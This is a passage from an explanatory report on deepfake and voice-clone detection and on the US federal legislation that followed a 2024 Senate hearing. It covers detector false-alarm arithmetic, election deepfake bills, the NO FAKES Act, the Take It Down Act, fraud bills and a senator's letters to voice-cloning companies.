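Deepfake detection avoids this problem because it works without the cooperation of whoever made the fake. Its weakness is false alarms, which would be a particular problem for Ahmed's idea of screening phone calls if few calls were fake.

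Suppose 100 of every 100,000 calls are fake, and the detector is right 98% of the time about both fake and real calls. It catches 98 of the fakes but also flags 2% of the 99,900 real calls, which is 1,998 false alarms. Fewer than 5% of its alarms are therefore correct. If its accuracy were the 87% Ahmed gave for unfamiliar voices and tracks, it would catch 87 fakes and raise 12,987 false alarms, or about 150 for each fake caught.

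Whether this is acceptable depends on what the phone company does with an alarm. A discreet warning on 2% of calls might be tolerable, and it could protect someone's savings. Blocking the calls would cut off almost 2,000 real callers to stop 98 impostors. The company could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but the detector would miss more fakes. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 98 impostors, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

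To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need to run it on 3,688 independent real recordings without a single false alarm. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculated this figure for watermark detectors, and the same arithmetic applies to deepfake detectors.

The "98 percent accuracy" that Ahmed quoted to the senators is not much use to a phone company by itself, because it does not separate missed fakes from false alarms. If one call in 1,000 is fake, a program that labels every call genuine would miss every fake and still be 99.9% accurate.

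## What Congress did afterwards

At the April 2024 hearing, Blumenthal said bipartisan bills on deepfakes were ready, and Hawley urged the leaders of both parties to schedule votes. By the autumn of 2026, none of those bills had become law. The main deepfake law Congress has passed since the hearing, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers sexual images but not cloned voices.

### The election bills

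The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Klobuchar and Hawley had introduced in 2023, came closest to the subject of the hearing. It would prohibit people and political committees from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money, according to The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. Candidates could also ask a court to stop the fake from being distributed and award damages, according to ModernAction's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, a summary for people writing to Congress.

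The Biden robocall fits this description almost exactly, although Biden would have had the right to sue, not the voters who got the call. The bill covers only AI-generated media, so the human impressionist Scanlan imagined could still record the same message.

Klobuchar's companion bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would require a disclaimer on political ads made largely with AI, even if the ads weren't deceptive. Ahmed endorsed this kind of labelling law.

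She chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which handles election law, and told the hearing she was already scheduling a committee vote. She wanted a wide margin to help the deepfake bill reach the full Senate quickly. In May 2024 the committee approved each bill 9 to 2. It also unanimously approved the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, which would have given election offices voluntary guidelines. The Senate passed none of the three, and they expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

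Free speech is the main objection to a ban on deceptive fakes, because political satire often relies on imitation. Klobuchar said this had made the bill hard to draft, and that lawyers from both parties had worked on what the Constitution would allow. The bill exempts satire, parody, and news reports that carry clear warnings. She also argued that platforms would be more willing to remove fakes if they could point to a federal law against them.

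It can still be hard to tell deception from commentary. Gupta told the senators that a deepfake of Biden announcing a military draft was an example of "political assassination". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told a House hearing in 2025 that a deepfake on the same theme, which he attributed to the Republican National Committee, was commentary on public events. He said courts had rightly overturned laws against false speech about politicians, and that using AI does not remove First Amendment protection.

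In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The law had allowed satire only if it was labeled. The federal bill's exemption is broader, which should help it in court, but a judge would still have to decide whether the government may punish false political speech at all.

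Klobuchar lost the committee chair when Republicans took control of the Senate in 2025. She reintroduced the deepfake bill that March, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records no progress since its referral to the Rules Committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, a law firm's list of pending bills, includes a House version by Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat. Either bill will expire with the current Congress if it has not passed by 3 January 2027.

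### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act has got further. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, leads the bill, and its supporters include Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Klobuchar. It would give people an intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explains. It would be illegal to distribute an AI replica of someone without their permission, or to offer a product designed mainly to make such replicas. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised deepfakes, and a platform that made no good-faith effort could face penalties of up to $750,000 for each "embodiment" of an unauthorised work.

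Blumenthal told the 2024 hearing that the proposal required both consent and watermarks. The consent rule is now the core of the bill, and it addresses the same problem as Resemble AI's consent clip. But the rule may not change much for voice-cloning companies, because a service with many lawful customers could argue that it was not designed mainly for unauthorised cloning, even if it only asks customers to tick a box confirming consent.

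Blackburn presents the bill partly as a defence against scammers, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Here too, the right would belong to the person imitated. If a fraudster cloned a man's voice to rob his grandmother, the man, not his grandmother, would have the claim under this bill, and he would first have to find the fraudster.

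The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, but Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the bill would push platforms to remove lawful material. That seems likely, because a platform would lose little by deleting a parody and could pay heavily for leaving up an illegal fake.

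Coons replied that the text was a "real compromise". It exempts parody, news and documentaries. It also lets people file a counter-notice if they think a platform has wrongly removed their work. The committee also limited liability for accidental resemblance to someone who is not famous. These changes would help a satirist in court, but they would help less in the last days of a campaign, when a video that reappears after a week may be useless.

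The technology industry is divided over the bill, which TikTok and YouTube support. More than 16,000 people signed a letter of support from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' and broadcasters' union.

On 30 September 2026, Cruz single-handedly blocked one of Blackburn's bills on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) says the bill would let people sue over AI deepfakes. It was almost certainly the NO FAKES Act. In June, Blackburn's office had said she was also negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would combine NO FAKES with child safety rules and override some state AI laws.

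### Lawsuits and licences

Hawley had argued at the hearing that companies would change only if people could sue them. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, is a large obstacle to such lawsuits because it generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He and Blumenthal believed it did not cover AI, and their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have made that explicit.

The bill was narrower than Hawley's speech suggested. It dealt with a company's own use or provision of generative AI, so it would have helped someone suing the maker of a deepfake tool. But it would have done little to help someone sue Instagram, Hawley's example, for hosting a fake made elsewhere. Hawley had tried to pass the bill in the Senate in December 2023, but Cruz objected, and it expired a year later.

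The two senators had also proposed a licensing framework, which Blumenthal described to the witnesses. An independent body would set standards and license AI models for release after tests like those the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. The framework would also include penalties and export controls. Blumenthal said he assumed, "for the sake of speed", that all the witnesses would agree that something like this made sense.

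Gupta called it a good start but wanted it to cover online platforms as well as AI companies. He later warned against copying China's state-driven approach, whereas Colman had named China among the places with more advanced rules than the United States. Ahmed never took a position on licences, and talked about watermarks when Blumenthal returned to him.

The framework never became a bill. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one with a similar aim, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems. Voice cloning does not need such an advanced system, so the act would probably not cover companies like Resemble AI.

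### The law that passed

Speakers at the 2024 hearing had repeatedly turned from elections to sexual deepfakes. Hawley described the case of Francesca Mani, a New Jersey tenth grader whose classmates had used an app to make fake nudes of her and her friends. Colman cited an estimate that 98% of deepfakes were pornographic.

Congress acted first on intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, passed the House 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish such images, whether real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such a short deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking them.

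Steptoe reports that in January 2026 the Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. Sexual deepfakes are easier for legislators to address than political ones because hardly anyone defends them as a contribution to public debate.

Two days after Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the Senate subcommittee that had heard Ahmed held another hearing on deepfakes, chaired by Blackburn. The witnesses included Brookman of Consumer Reports, as well as the country singer Martina McBride and a YouTube policy executive, who both supported the NO FAKES Act. The discussion had moved from elections towards people whose voices and faces had been copied.

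### The House hearing of July 2025

By the time the House Judiciary subcommittee on crime met on 16 July 2025, the focus was fraud and child abuse. Andy Biggs, the Arizona Republican who chaired it, described a Colorado mother who heard what sounded like her daughter pleading for help. She wired $1,000 to scammers in Mexico, who had cloned her daughter's voice from a short clip online. Zara Perumal, whose company Overwatch Data tracks cybercrime, described calls in which scammers use a grandchild's cloned voice to claim to be in hospital and short of money.

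Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told the hearing that AI-enabled scams had risen 456% in a year. The figure came from the company's own website for reporting scams. He did not say how many reports the increase started from, so it could have been a small number.

Biggs asked the witnesses what protection he would have if someone maliciously made a deepfake of him saying something horrible. Venzke said that defamation law applied whether or not AI was used. Redbord and Andrew Bowne, a law lecturer at George Washington University, thought existing law left gaps. Bowne suggested new offences for malicious deepfakes and longer sentences for crimes that AI makes worse.

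Perumal asked for public education and easier sharing of technology between companies and government. Redbord wanted money for investigators' training and tools, including software for authenticating media. He said every investigator would need access to tools like those sold by his company, TRM. Ahmed's company also sold part of the solution he proposed.

Nobody proposed watermarks in the oral testimony, according to the House Judiciary Committee transcript. Venzke warned against some measures that might make detection work. He said that requirements to search people's messages or weaken encryption would increase government surveillance and in some cases might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. This is a serious problem for any plan to scan private calls and chats for cloned voices.

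Venzke also defended the states' freedom to pass their own laws. Two weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. He said it was unclear whether laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice from simulation, would have survived the moratorium.

Only five members of the subcommittee attended. Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican, said he wished more of his colleagues had come, though he was enjoying the extra time for questions.

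### Fraud bills and letters to companies

Two later bills deal with fraud directly. One is the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced in November 2025. It would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI and make using AI to impersonate a federal official a specific crime.

The similarly named AI Fraud Accountability Act followed in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, it would prohibit using a "digital impersonation" to cheat someone out of money, documents or anything else of value. The person impersonated could be real or invented, and prosecutors could pursue offenders abroad. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, sponsor the bill in the Senate. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August,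 lists it as pending.

The new crime would carry up to three years in prison, which adds little because ordinary wire fraud already carries up to 20. The rest of the bill looks more useful. It would let the Federal Trade Commission act against offenders and require NIST, the federal standards institute, to convene a working group of officials, companies and scientists. NIST would then publish advice on detecting and tracing fakes and update it every year.

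On 16 April 2026, Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote about scams to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, but not to Resemble AI. Consumer Reports had tested the first three and found that they relied on customers' own assurances of consent.

She asked whether the companies check that speakers have consented, for example by requiring audio recorded in real time or a unique script. She also asked whether they watermark their output, and whether the public and the police can read the watermark. She had other questions about blocking phrases common in scams and about the cloning of children's voices. She pointed out to ElevenLabs that it advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which could suit romance scammers.

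Hassan asked for numbers in many of her questions, such as how many users ElevenLabs had banned for fraud and what percentage of attempts to clone prohibited public figures it stopped. Those answers would be more informative than a company's description of its own safeguards, which was most of what the senators got in 2024. But as a member of the minority party, she could not compel a reply.

### Ahmed's recommendations and the nearest rules

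California and the European Union have gone further than Congress on watermarks. The EU has a new marking requirement, and California's AI Transparency Act requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio they generate and to offer a free tool that detects it. California legislators moved the Act's start date from January to 2 August 2026.

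The free tool that California requires from each provider only has to recognise that provider's own output, so it is closer to a reader for the PerTh watermark than to Ahmed's free detector.

| Recommendation | Nearest measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI election content | AI Transparency in Elections Act | Passed committee in May 2024; expired in January 2025 |
| Public database of AI election content | No close match in the bills above | None |
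| Watermark all election audio | EU and California marking rules, which cover AI output but not genuine speeches | EU: applies to older systems since 2 December 2026; California: start date set for 2 August 2026 |
| Certify and stress-test watermarks | NIST advice under the AI Fraud Accountability Act, without certification | Pending in August 2026 |
| Detection tools on platforms | California's free tools, from AI providers only | Start date set for 2 August 2026 |
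| Voter education | Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, for officials only | Passed committee in May 2024; expired in January 2025 |
| Deepfake exercises inside organisations | No close match in the bills above | None |
| National task force | NIST working group under the AI Fraud Accountability Act | Pending in August 2026 |
| Penalties for malicious election use | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, without the loss of broadcasting licences | In Senate committee since March 2025 |

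### Whether the testimony had any influence

Little of the later activity shown in the table seems to have resulted from Ahmed's testimony. The proposals senators promoted at the hearing all predated his appearance. He endorsed a labelling bill that Klobuchar had already written, and she was already arranging the committee vote that followed a month later. The hearing may have helped to build support for that vote, but the other witnesses and the robocall itself would account for much of that effect.

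None of the federal bills described above would watermark candidates' speeches, certify watermarks or create a public database of AI election content. These were Ahmed's more distinctive ideas, and their adoption would have been better evidence of his influence.

Hassan's questions about consent checks, watermarks and public detection tools overlap with what Ahmed described, but her letter to ElevenLabs credits Consumer Reports and the news outlet Proof and does not mention him. Nobody mentioned him at the House hearing. Roll Call traces parts of the NO FAKES Act to Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Ahmed's testimony may still have influenced Congress, since staff can use testimony without citing it, but there is no good evidence that it did.

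His company did come up again before the same Senate subcommittee in May 2025, in Brookman's account of the Consumer Reports tests.
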